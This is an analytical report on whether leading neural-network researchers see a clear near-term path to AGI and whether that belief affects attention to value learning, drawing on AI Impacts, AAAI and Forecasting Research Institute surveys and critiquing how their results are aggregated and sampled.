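# Do leading neural-network researchers see a clear near-term path to AGI, and does that belief shape what they work on?

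## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. People disagree about exactly what counts as AGI and how close today's systems are to it, but several well-funded companies have made building it their stated goal. These companies use neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from a very large set of adjustable numbers. An automated training procedure repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the network does well on examples.

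The claim is that most leading neural-network researchers see a clear, near-term path to AGI, and that this belief leads those extending current methods to give little attention to value learning, the problem of getting a machine to learn what people want.

That is two claims. The first is about what researchers believe, and a good enough poll could settle it. The second is that this belief affects what they work on, which is much harder to establish. The first could be true and the second false. Most leading researchers might see the path and worry more about value learning because of it. Or they might neglect value learning because it is hard or doesn't interest them, and would neglect it even if they thought AGI was a century away.

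"Current methods" here means large neural networks trained first on huge amounts of data and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards the network for good results and makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. The term also includes gradual improvements to both steps. Scaling means improving such a model by adding computing power, data and parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) without changing the basic method.

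### What people are predicting

A researcher's timeline is a probability distribution over the year in which AGI arrives. Writers usually reduce it to the year by which the researcher gives AGI even odds of arriving, which loses a lot of information. Two researchers who both name 2050 can still disagree about the next ten years, with one giving AGI a 2% chance of arriving in that time and the other 25%.

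Definitions of AGI also vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI and closely related concepts. The one in OpenAI's charter is based on performance at "most economically valuable work". A stricter one requires machines to match or beat the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Another requires the versatility of a well-educated adult, without reference to jobs.

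Surveys often ask instead about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The research group AI Impacts uses a very demanding definition in its surveys, under which HLMI is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than ...". This wording goes back to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). A 2019 survey, the basis of *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), required only that machines do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. An earlier poll by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom set an even lower standard, that machines can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

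All three go by the initials HLMI, and people mix them up. Sarma and colleagues, whose text was mostly written by language models under human review, at one point attribute Müller and Bostrom's wording to an AI Impacts survey. Here, HLMI has the AI Impacts meaning unless otherwise noted.

The same surveys ask separately about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could take over every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) told respondents to think "feasibility, not adoption", so a country that had the machines but kept its human surgeons out of habit would still count as having reached this point. Respondents date the two milestones very differently, even though they nearly coincide in principle because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. This is a framing effect, a change in survey answers caused by a question's wording rather than its substance.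 Part of the reason may be that respondents have to think about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers before they answer the automation question.

AGI could also exist for years before it has major effects. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different events. A belief about a path to AGI concerns the first event, the creation of AGI.

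### Most, leading, clear, near-term

With the target fixed, the truth of the first claim still hangs on four words.

"Near-term" is the easiest term to define. A researcher expects near-term AGI if they give it at least a 50% chance of arriving within ten years of when they speak. Any cutoff is arbitrary, but ten years is practical because surveys include direct questions about it.

"Clear" describes the route to AGI, not the date. Someone who extrapolates from rising capabilities might expect AGI within ten years but have no idea which methods will produce it, so they have a short timeline without a clear path. Someone else might think that scaling will be enough but that the necessary computing power is forty years away, which gives them a clear path that is not near-term.

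How strictly we read "clear" makes a large difference. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019), Gleave, then a doctoral student working on AI safety at Berkeley, put the chance that current techniques would lead to AGI at 10–20% if that meant only small variants of those techniques plus more computing power. He put it at 40–50% if it meant that a typical AI researcher of the day could read a thesis describing AGI and follow it without too much work. This second reading even allowed for dropping backpropagation and gradient descent, the procedures by which present networks learn. It would be odd to call a path clear if somebody still had to invent the replacement for these procedures. We therefore use the narrow reading, in which a researcher sees a clear path if they think current methods, with gradual improvements, will more likely than not be enough.

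The claim requires the same researchers to believe both that the path to AGI is clear and that AGI is near. This requirement is easy to overlook when the two beliefs are measured in different polls. If 60% of a group expect AGI within ten years and 60% think current methods suffice, the share who believe both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

"Leading" needs a checkable test, such as a major prize, very high citations, or scientific leadership of a frontier laboratory (one that trains the most capable models). These tests pick out different people, so any claim about "leading" researchers has to say which test it uses. Polls of "experts" often don't meet any of them. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), only 29 of the 170 people who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey were among the 100 most cited authors in AI. The largest group, 72 people,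 had attended a conference on AGI, and attendees might well lean towards early dates.

Another poll went to 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Fellowship does indicate standing in AI as a whole, but not specifically in neural networks. The respondents included Geoffrey Hinton, known for neural networks, and Ed Feigenbaum, known for expert systems built from hand-written rules. Running an AI company is not a test of scientific standing. Sam Altman heads OpenAI without having been a researcher, although Dario Amodei came to head Anthropic through research.

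The last term, "most", means more than half of a group fixed in advance, including the members who never give interviews. Prominent figures in the field disagree about the route to AGI, and their statements don't show which side has the majority. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the Nobel laureate who runs Google DeepMind, called today's systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, went further and said that large language models, the text-trained networks behind today's chatbots, would never reach humanlike intelligence. Top executives at OpenAI and Anthropic hold a starkly different position.

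### Whether seeing a path makes people care more or less

The second claim adds two terms, alignment and value learning. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Some writers use the word more broadly. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), for example, says the values may be those of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Value learning is one approach to alignment, in which the machine infers what people want from their behaviour, judgements or words instead of starting with a fixed goal.

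An early example of value learning came from Amodei's group at OpenAI in 2017. People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better one, and a model learned to predict their picks. A descendant of that technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is now a routine step in building chatbots. Since builders already do some value learning, the claim that they neglect it is worth arguing about only if it refers to the harder version, which is learning what people want well enough to trust a system more capable than its users.

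One can just as easily predict that believing in a clear, near-term path would lead researchers to work more on safety, not to neglect it. This report calls that the urgency prediction. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer who blogs as jefftk, summarised Amodei's argument that researchers had put most of their effort into getting machines to predict and act, and far less into giving them complex goals. Work on goals has a chance to catch up if AGI takes a long time, but it may not if AGI needs only extensions of existing systems and a lot of scaling, and the risk is then much higher. Kaufman gave a further reason in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update* (2017), that the more AGI resembles what researchers already have, the more of today's safety work will carry over to it. A researcher who sees a clear, near-term path therefore has less time for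 safety work and a better idea of what to work on.

The opposite view is that building feels like the whole job. Bergal (2020), in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on an attitude he considered fairly common in machine learning but did not endorse. The attitude is that people will "try a bunch of stuff" to get the AI to do what they want, some problems will come up, and they will probably solve them. Someone who thinks this way and also believes that the remaining steps to AGI are known would treat value learning as a problem to fix when it comes up. This is the building prediction, and the claim about neglect depends on it. But someone who expects AGI in 2100 could hold the same attitude, in which case belief in a clear near-term path isn't what causes the neglect.

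People who see no path to AGI may also put off safety work because it seems too early. Gleave told AI Impacts that many researchers considered safety work "very premature", since hundreds of times more people would naturally be working on the problem closer to the time. Kaufman found this reasoning fairly persuasive. In *Superintelligence Risk Project* (2017) he wrote that if AGI is far off, safety research gets easier as the rest of the field advances, and waiting reduces the risk of solving a problem that turns out not to apply.

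The urgency prediction and the too-early prediction both imply that attention to value learning rises as AGI comes to seem nearer. The building prediction implies that it falls, or at least doesn't rise. A laboratory full of people who see a path and don't work on value learning is therefore not useful evidence unless we know whether comparable people who see no path work on it more. If neither group works on it much, something other than seeing a path is probably responsible.

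Kaufman noticed that some people are willing to work on a problem that has only about a 15% chance of being the right one if the payoff is large enough. Such a person may consider value learning urgent even while thinking AGI within ten years is far less likely than not. A comparison that splits researchers at even odds would count this person among those who expect AGI later, and would understate how much beliefs about timing affect what researchers work on.

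### What each kind of evidence can show

Surveys are the only way to learn what a majority thinks. They can do this even though experts have no track record in predicting AGI, a standard complaint about such surveys, because the question here is what researchers believe, not whether they are right. The problem is who answers. The survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* went to 1,634 researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Conference authors include both students and their supervisors, so unless the results separate the two groups, a majority of authors may not be a majority of leaders. To show how belief affects work, a survey helps most if it asks the same person when AGI will come and what deserves priority. Averages for a whole field can't show whether the people who expect AGI soon are the ones who neglect value learning.

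Public statements have the opposite strengths. The speakers are named, so their standing is easy to check, but they are not a random sample. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at Cambridge, told Fortune (2025) that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are probably more likely to work at the companies investing heavily in them. If he is right, the optimism of laboratory leaders is weak evidence of what researchers elsewhere believe. This self-selection would also make it harder to tell how belief affects research. Optimism might lead someone to take a job where the employer sets the priorities, which is a different effect from convincing them that value learning is unimportant.

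Interviews are the best source for why researchers hold their views, but they are close to useless for estimating how many researchers share them. Bergal and her colleagues spoke to five people, chosen for their relative optimism that advanced AI would be safe. Interviewees may also be unwilling to share their views publicly. Kaufman let his interviewees withdraw at any time, and one did so after a long back-and-forth over the draft, so that person's views were never published.

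What researchers publish and what laboratories pay for are harder to fake than what they say. This conduct is good evidence of what people neglect, but not of why they neglect it. Amodei told Kaufman that promising directions far outnumbered researchers, so what gets explored depends heavily on what researchers happen to find interesting. Counting papers by label can also mislead. Gleave thought that people who had never heard of AI safety were doing the vast majority of the relevant research, often because they wanted a robot to do something and couldn't get it to.

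Extending current methods doesn't prove that a researcher sees a path to AGI. Gleave thought those methods were the best option available but still reasonably unlikely to succeed, and he noted that many people use them for applications unrelated to AGI. The strongest evidence that belief shapes work would come from following the same people over time and finding someone who came to believe that scaling was enough and then moved towards or away from value learning.

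## Surveys that ask when AGI will arrive

For most of the history of such surveys, AI researchers have typically predicted human-level machines around the middle of this century. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a poll from 2012 and 2013 in which the median estimate was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. These estimates are now mostly of historical interest, because few of the respondents were highly cited and the poll took place before neural networks came to dominate the field.

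AI Impacts has since run a much larger series of four surveys, asking nearly the same questions each time of people who had recently published at leading venues. In 2022 it wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published the previous year at NeurIPS and ICML, the two main machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it widened the pool to everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six AI conferences and journals. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the team collected about 21,800 names, found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and got 2,778 replies from the 18,459 addresses that worked.

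AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. It wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. AI Impacts removed the people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents in the analysis.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Even odds of HLMI by | Even odds of full automation of labour by |
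|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 22% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The HLMI date moved only about two years closer in the six years to 2022. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) gave a preliminary date of 2059 and noted that the expected wait had fallen from 45 years to 37, but six years of that drop were the time that had passed since the earlier survey. The date then moved 13 years closer between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, and another five years closer by the end of 2024.

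The wider pool doesn't explain the jump, because in 2023 the NeurIPS and ICML authors gave an HLMI date within about three months of everyone else's. Researchers did change their minds, or at least their answers. Because of how AI Impacts calculates the headline dates, they don't show how many researchers now expect HLMI soon.

### How three answers become one curve

AI Impacts asks half of the respondents how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asks the other half for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each person supplies three points on a curve that shows the probability that HLMI will have arrived by each future year.

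AI Impacts then fits a full curve to each person's three points. It uses the gamma distribution, which statisticians often use for waiting times because it starts at zero and can have a long tail to the right. Two numbers fix the curve's form, a shape k and a scale θ. The probability density at t years from now is t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ), divided by a constant that makes the total probability equal 1. Adding up the density from now until t years from now gives F(t), the probability of arrival by then. A computer searches for the k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared differences between F(t) and the person's three answers.

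A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points exactly, so this step distorts some answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and found that some answers were badly distorted. One respondent gave a 90% chance of an event within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. But when Adamczewski refitted all the answers with more flexible curves, the overall result barely changed.

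For each future year, AI Impacts takes the mean of the probabilities from every person's curve. With n people, the average curve is (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n, where Fᵢ(t) is person i's curve. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

To see what can go wrong, imagine a survey in 2023 with two respondents. Ana gives HLMI even odds by 2030 and Ben gives it even odds by 2100. Their curves might look like this:

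| Year | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 2040 | 84% | 2% | 43% |
| 2050 | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| 2100 | 100% | 50% | 75% |

The survey would report even odds by 2050, even though Ana thinks HLMI will almost certainly exist by then and Ben thinks it almost certainly won't. If a third person joins who agrees with Ana, the average reaches 50% in about 2036, six years later than the date that two of the three people gave. The average date depends on everyone's probabilities, including how late the most sceptical people expect HLMI, so it doesn't measure what most people think.

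Another way to combine the curves is to take the median probability for each year instead of the mean. The median curve reaches 50% at the median of respondents' own 50% dates, so it does tell us something about majorities. Adamczewski used it, though he had very low confidence that it was an improvement overall. For HLMI, he found that the median curve starts out below the mean curve, because a minority with very early dates pulls up the mean in the near term. The typical respondent therefore thinks HLMI is less likely in the next decade than the published curve shows.

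### How many expect HLMI within ten or twenty years

For each question in the 2023 survey, Adamczewski lists the median of the raw answers and the answers at the 15th and 85th percentiles. We can use these to estimate how many respondents gave HLMI at least a 50% chance of arriving by a particular time.

Among respondents who were given fixed probabilities, the median estimate for when HLMI becomes 50% likely was 20 years, and the 15th percentile was seven years. The share who expected a 50% chance within ten years must therefore be between 15% and 50%, and linear interpolation between those two points gives about 23%.

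Respondents who were given fixed years and asked for the chance of HLMI by then were more sceptical. Only about 15% of them gave it even odds or better within ten years, since the 85th percentile answer was 50%. For twenty years, the median answer was 30% and the 85th percentile was 75%. Linear interpolation between those two points suggests that about a third gave it at least even odds.

The two groups were nearly the same size, so we can average them. In October 2023, about a fifth of respondents expected HLMI within ten years in the sense used here, and between two fifths and a half expected it within twenty. These estimates are rough because answers cluster at round numbers such as ten years and 50%, but no plausible correction would raise the ten-year share above half.

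Most respondents to the later survey probably still didn't expect AGI within ten years. Between 2023 and 2024, the average wait fell by a quarter, from 24 years to 18. If everyone's wait had shrunk by a quarter, the median would be about 15 years even among people who were given fixed probabilities, the wording that produces earlier dates.

The twenty-year result is less stable, because whether a majority of researchers expected HLMI within twenty years depends on whether they were asked for a date or a probability. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the average curves reach a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years under one wording and 34 under the other. Respondents were assigned a wording at random, so the two groups should have had about the same beliefs. Many researchers may not have a settled view on HLMI in the 2040s and may make one up when asked.

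### Every task or every job

Wording has a much larger effect when AI Impacts asks about full automation of labour instead of HLMI. In 2023 the average date for full automation was 2116, 69 years after the HLMI date. The gap was 77 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022, and Portfolio reports a gap of 56 years for the latest survey.

The two answers are hard to reconcile if taken literally, since the two milestones should nearly coincide. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether the respondents really expect to build AI that does everything better than we do and "then effectively sit on that for several generations". He suspected that they were choosing not to think too hard about the question.

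This is a little unfair to the individual respondents, because AI Impacts gives each person only a random subset of the questions. The 2023 HLMI date comes from 1,714 people and the full-automation date from 774, so at least 940 of those who dated HLMI gave no usable date for full automation and can't have contradicted themselves. But the random assignment also makes the result worse for the surveys as a whole, because it means the gap comes from the questions rather than from two groups that happen to disagree.

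Katja Grace and her co-authors say in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they don't know why the HLMI and full-automation forecasts differ. They point out two differences between the questions besides the definitions. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The full-automation question also comes after questions about specific jobs, and in the last of those, respondents name a job they think would be among the last to be automated. In 2023 the largest category of answers to that question was computer and mathematical work, the respondents' own field. Perhaps a job looks harder to automate when you know it well and are thinking about its details.

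The gap between the answers about "tasks" and "occupations" matters more than any of the dates for judging whether researchers see a clear path to AGI. Someone who sees a clear path could be wrong about how long it will take, but shouldn't give a date seven decades later because the question said "occupations" instead of "tasks". The gap suggests that many respondents, perhaps most, are not basing their dates on a specific plan for reaching AGI, though a minority may be.

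Changes in the forecast dates suggest the same thing. AI Impacts also asks about narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the dates for the 32 milestones included in both moved one year closer on average, while the HLMI date moved thirteen years closer. Nearer dates have less room to move, so we should expect some difference. Still, it looks as though researchers changed their overall view of AI's progress much more than their estimates for individual milestones.

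There is some reason to prefer the HLMI date to the one for full automation. AI Impacts also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Extending each person's answer in a straight line gives a median of 19 more years, which is close to the 24 years from the HLMI question and far from the 93 years for full automation. But an area reaching human level is not the same as machines doing everything, and a straight-line projection leaves out the acceleration that most respondents reported.

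Adamczewski treats the two questions as different wordings of the same one and gives them equal weight. He gets a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He worries that publishing two dates lets readers pick the one they like. He checked 20 papers that cite the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date, and six of those gave only the HLMI date. So people who know about these surveys mostly know the earlier date.

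### Whether leading researchers are in the sample

The evidence so far covers published researchers in general rather than leading ones. AI Impacts has some evidence on how well its 2023 survey represents leading researchers, because it looked up the public records of random samples of 369 people who replied and 589 who didn't. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited. The share of people working in industry was 61% as large among those who replied as among those who didn't.

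Senior researchers are therefore present but under-represented. This would bias the dates only if senior researchers gave different ones, and the paper found no significant effect of either citations or time in the field. But the test was weak. It split 229 people into four groups by citations, with at most 63 in each, and answers about HLMI vary so much that the true averages of neighbouring groups could easily differ by several years without the test detecting it. The top quarter of a sample of conference authors is also a much broader group than the few people the field would call its leaders.

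Region had a clearer effect on forecasts than rank. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. In 2016 and 2022, researchers with North American degrees also gave later dates than those with Asian degrees. Nobody has a good explanation for this difference, and a list of "leading researchers" drawn mainly from people trained in the West could miss it.

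The most serious gap is in the coverage of researchers at the frontier laboratories. AI Impacts finds respondents through papers, and these companies have been publishing less at the venues it uses. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks their researchers are probably under-represented in the latest survey. The 2023 comparison of industry with academia doesn't help much, because "industry" includes both people who train the largest models and people who work on product recommendations for a shop.

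There is some evidence that researchers at frontier laboratories hold different views from academics. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from frontier laboratories and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than the laboratory researchers that AI would bring explosive growth. This finding doesn't concern when AGI will arrive, and 25 interviews can't establish an average. But if "leading" researchers are those who direct the science at frontier laboratories, the large surveys don't cover them.

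### Who answers, and how carefully

When few people respond to a survey, those who care most about the subject can dominate the results. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys like these may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Only 15% of people replied in 2023 and 10% in 2024, so this could easily have happened.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that AI Impacts expected the problem and took steps against it. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. The team also tested payment on a small group, found that offering $50 clearly raised the response rate, and then offered it to everyone. Of those who started the survey, 95% finished, and on average 96% of those who saw a question about their opinions answered it. A response rate of 15% is also fairly normal for a survey of this size. One analysis of 199 surveys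 suggests that about 10% is typical when more than 20,000 people are invited.

Grace and her colleagues also asked people how much they had thought about when HLMI would arrive. Only 7.6% said "a great deal", so it's unlikely that AGI enthusiasts dominated the survey. But this figure supports Mowshowitz's position at least as much as theirs. If more than nine in ten respondents hadn't thought a great deal about the timing of HLMI, the dates are mostly quick guesses by people who know a lot about a related subject. The survey took a median of about 16 minutes, and the dates were only one part of it.

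Quick guesses still count as beliefs, but we wouldn't expect them to affect what researchers work on. A researcher who came up with "20 years" on the spot in October 2023 probably didn't pick a research topic because of it.

Researchers may also underestimate how much they disagree with each other. When AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot". But in Adamczewski's combined analysis, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. Many people who think their colleagues agree with them must be mistaken. We should therefore be cautious about claims that "everyone in the field" expects AGI soon, or that nobody does, even when they come from researchers in the field.

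### Surveys from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Its panel includes not only AI scientists but also industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events in general). Its demanding definition of AGI requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

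The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

People often quote 2050 as this panel's date for AGI without mentioning that the date is conditional. Someone who held all the experts' median answers would give AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2039 (a quarter of 80%) and a 40% chance by 2050. They wouldn't give it a 50% chance until about 2057, so they wouldn't expect AGI in the near term.

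The question is also unusual in asking experts to predict what panelists will say. An expert who is sure that AGI will arrive in 2035, but expects colleagues to argue about it for ten years, should answer 2045. In an earlier round, the institute asked what share of panelists would say that AI in 2030 most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. The average expert's answer was 23%, and the institute reported it as if it were the probability of the scenario. But someone who thinks rapid progress is nearly impossible could still expect 23% of a panel to claim that it happened. A commenter called titotal helped expose the error, and the institute corrected its wording, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* on the Effective Altruism Forum.

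A much smaller poll had very different results. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), an article on a Romanian technology site, describes a survey of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. Of these, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. In total, 66% (68 people) thought AGI was already here or at most five years away.

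This is the only survey here in which most respondents see near-term AGI, and several things could explain that. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. That is far easier to satisfy than the AI Impacts standard for HLMI, "every task better and more cheaply". The definition probably explains much of the difference, since hardly anyone could claim that HLMI already exists. The poll also came nearly two years after the latest AI Impacts survey, in a period of fast progress. Its sample is weaker too, with 103 people who have written or contributed to papers, including unreviewed preprints, compared with thousands of authors from selective venues.

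I would still give the poll some weight. The Cybernews definition is closer than HLMI to what most people mean by AGI, and a two-thirds majority would still be a majority after allowing for a fair amount of sampling error. Quite possibly, most published researchers now expect something they would call AGI to arrive within ten years. But about half of the same 103 people said that AGI still needs a fundamental discovery.

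### How earlier forecasts have turned out

Some of the shorter-term forecasts can now be checked, unlike those for 2047. In its survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of the longest software tasks that a model can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted that the best result by the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours, while the median superforecaster predicted 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

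On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already higher than the public's forecast for December and within half an hour of the other two forecasts.

Forecasters had also underestimated AI progress in mathematics. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected predictions from 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025. One question was about FrontierMath, a set of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that scored 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that this already exceeded the median pre-announcement forecast for the end of 2025. These respondents weren't selected for expertise, so their underestimate is better evidence about informed observers in general than about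 researchers.

Experts may sometimes overestimate progress. When AI Impacts compared its 2016 and 2023 surveys, the predicted dates for 15 of 18 narrow tasks had moved later, which suggests that the 2016 respondents had been too optimistic about those tasks. The recent wrong forecasts all underestimated progress, but they were about benchmarks, and a model can do well on a benchmark years before it can replace anyone at work.

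If researchers notice that progress keeps outrunning their forecasts, we'd expect them to bring their AGI dates forward, and the December 2024 survey would already be out of date. The best check is to survey the same people twice. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters to rate the likely impact of AI by 2040, first in the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026. On its scale, 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity and 9 is a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 over those nine months.

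## Surveys that ask whether current methods lead to AGI

Polls about when AGI will arrive can't show whether people see a clear path to it. The best-known poll about the path comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society that covers all of AI research. AAAI ran it alongside a study that 24 experienced researchers wrote between the summer of 2024 and spring 2025. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought that scaling existing systems was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

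Fortune contrasted this result with Altman's and Amodei's predictions of early AGI, and concluded that most academics in the field seem to agree with LeCun. If Fortune is right, that casts doubt on the claim that most leading researchers see a clear near-term path to AGI. But this conclusion depends heavily on who answered the survey and what they took "scaling" to mean.

### Who answered

AAAI (2025) received survey responses from 475 people for the report of its Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research. About 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and roughly one in five were students. The corporate group was about 90 people across all kinds of companies, so only some of them could have worked at frontier laboratories. The survey also did not try to single out leading researchers, and students' answers counted as much as theirs.

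The 76% probably doesn't represent all 475 people either, because respondents chose which of the survey's 17 topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI (AI with a physical body, such as a robot). *AI Perception vs. Reality*, AAAI's chapter on hype, reports that 36% answered its questions. If the share for the AGI questions was in the same range, about 150 to 260 people answered them.

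Even 150 respondents would be enough to rule out chance as the explanation for the result, since the margin of error would be about seven points. Self-selection is a bigger worry, and AAAI warns about it. Its effect on the result is hard to guess, because questions about AGI might attract either enthusiasts or people who are tired of hearing about it.

AAAI's membership is also much broader than neural-network research. It includes people who work on planning, logic and constraint solving, some of whom feel overshadowed. In its chapter on reasoning, AAAI describes formal methods as "considerably less in vogue" than generative AI and suggests that researchers should do more to publicise their successes. These experts may well be right about scaling, but the claim is about leading neural-network researchers, and a majority of AAAI respondents could doubt scaling even if most of those researchers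 didn't.

### How much symbolic AI human-level reasoning needs

AAAI also asked for the minimum percentage of symbolic techniques that human-level reasoning would require, and 61.8% of those who answered said at least 50%. Symbolic AI is the older approach, in which programs follow explicit rules and logical relationships instead of learning patterns from data. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, which first appeared in Nature, took the result to mean that most respondents want "a heavy dose" of symbolic AI.

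Of those who answered, 61.8% said 50% or more, but more people said 25% or less (38.2%) than said 75% or more (24.8%). Since 61.8 and 38.2 add up to 100, nobody gave a figure between 25% and 50%, which suggests that respondents chose from a short list of round numbers. If so, about 37% chose 50%, as people often do when they aren't sure what a question means.

This question is ambiguous because "half" could mean half of the code, the computing time or the steps in an argument. In the same set of questions, only 23.7% of respondents said that a process must use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning. The two views are compatible, but they don't suggest that most respondents want to go back to hand-written logic.

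Many existing systems already combine neural networks with symbolic methods. Scientific American counts programming languages such as Python as symbolic, and describes a system called Program-Aided Language, in which a language model translates a question into Python code, uses the code to solve it and states the answer in words. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo used a neural network to pick out promising moves, so it had to search only a small part of a tree of about 10^170 possible Go positions. A survey respondent who thinks human-level reasoning must be half symbolic might therefore be imagining a complete departure from current methods, or only a chatbot with good tools.

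The choice of question may partly reflect who led the study. Francesca Rossi, AAAI's president at the time, works at IBM, which is backing combinations of neural and symbolic methods as a path to AGI. In *Beyond big models*, an article on IBM's website, she told Brodsky that a language model might generate an answer and a symbolic component could then check whether it makes logical sense. Another president might have asked about memory or new learning algorithms, though this doesn't mean that respondents' answers were biased.

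Some of the most prominent neural-network researchers oppose adding symbolic methods. LeCun has called the symbolic approach "incompatible" with neural-network learning, according to Scientific American. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner known for his work on reinforcement learning, said that adding a more hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake". But LeCun agrees with the AAAI majority that scaling up language models won't be enough, so doubts about scaling aren't limited to people who favour symbolic AI.

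### Scaling and extending are different

The main weakness of the 76% figure is that the word "scaling" can be read narrowly. TechSpot paraphrased the question as being about "adding more computing power and data to current AI models", and that reading leaves out much of what researchers at AI companies work on.

A laboratory is scaling current methods if, for example, it trains a model ten times larger than last year's in exactly the same way. It is extending them if it changes the method a little, such as by using reinforcement learning to teach a model of the same size to work through a problem at length before answering, or to write and run code when it gets stuck. The result is still a large neural network trained on data and refined by reinforcement learning. The laboratory would be replacing current methods if it built a system that didn't use a neural network, or found a completely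 different way for a neural network to learn.

In this report, someone sees a clear path to AGI if they think scaling and extending current methods will probably be enough together. The AAAI question, taken literally, is only about scaling, so a respondent could answer "very unlikely" and still think that another five years of gradual improvements would produce AGI. One person's answers to the two questions can differ widely, as Gleave's two estimates for current techniques showed.

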